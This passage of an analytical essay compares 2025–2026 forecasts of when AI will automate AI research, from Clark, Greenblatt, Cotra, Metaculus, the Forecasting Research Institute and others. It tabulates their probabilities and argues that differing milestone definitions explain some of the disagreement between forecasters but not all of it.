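AI progress may also have reached a speed that the AI Futures Project had considered very unlikely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's report that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. If the 1.7 is right, his logarithmic score is at least 3.2. But the 1.7 is based on METR's rough estimates of the total speedup and of AI's share in it, so the score won't be reliable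 until the outcome is clear.

One-year forecasts are the most practical way to build a track record. The bullish forecasters whose 2025 predictions Wiblin discussed for 80,000 Hours did well on benchmarks, whereas the forecasts from the institute's broader expert panel were too low. The bullish forecasters did worse on revenue, which doubled 2.2 times instead of the 1.3 times they expected. A forecaster with a good record on benchmarks may still be a poor guide to how quickly companies adopt AI, and an even less certain guide to when AI will automate research.

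### How much of the disagreement is about the milestone?

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement at about 30% by the end of 2027 and more than 60% by the end of 2028. He didn't expect it in 2026. These figures imply that if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, it has at least about a 43% chance of happening in 2028 (30/70).

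He argues that most AI research is ordinary engineering. Researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. AI was already good at such work. In one Anthropic task, models speed up the training of a small language model. A person needs four to eight hours to make the training four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a 2.9-times speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged 52 times in April 2026. On another test, in which AI agents improve small models with further training, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions that professional researchers had trained.

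Clark conceded that AI could not yet come up with radical new ideas, but he thought it could still improve itself without them, though more slowly. This makes his milestone easier to reach than Greenblatt's, because an AI that slowly builds its successor would meet it even if the company still had good reason to keep its human researchers.

The table compares his forecast with others. The Metaculus figures are based on the assumption that probability is spread evenly between the quartiles. Greenblatt's first figure comes from his post for Redwood Research.

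| Forecaster | Milestone | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | AI does all AI research and development | 15% before 2029 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | A company could dismiss its researchers and engineers and keep 75% of its pace | 10% by the end of 2026 |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | A company could dismiss its researchers and keep about 95% of its pace | 26% by the end of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | About 20% by 2039 |
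| Clark, May 2026 | AI could plausibly build its own successor without people | 30% by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | First weakly general AI | About 65% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | First general AI | About 32% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
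| Zvi, November 2026 | AI can fully automate AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's widely quoted 23% for rapid AI progress by 2030 is the share of its panel that the panel expected to say later that the rapid scenario had come closest to reality. It doesn't belong in this list because it isn't the probability of that scenario. A forecaster could be certain that progress would be slower and still expect 23% of the panel to disagree. The institute revised its report after titotal and others pointed out that it had presented the figure as a probability.

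The two Metaculus rows give the cleanest measure of how much the forecast depends on the choice of milestone. Both come from the same platform on the same day, and probably from many of the same forecasters, but the chance of reaching the easier milestone by the end of 2028 is twice that of reaching the harder one.

Clark and Greenblatt published their forecasts a month apart, and their figures for the end of 2028 differ by 34 points. But if Clark's milestone arrives a year before Greenblatt's, Clark's 30% for the end of 2027 should be compared with Greenblatt's 26% for the end of 2028. A one-year lag between the milestones would therefore explain all but 4 points of the difference.

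Definitions explain much less of the gap between the expert panel and Metaculus. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by March 2029. A few weeks earlier, the experts' answers implied about a 20% chance by 2039. The Metaculus milestone is stricter in one respect, since it requires a robot. The panel's AGI has to cover every desk job, and panel members have to notice and agree that it does, which could take a few years. These differences can hardly explain a full decade, so most of the gap is probably a real disagreement about the speed of progress.
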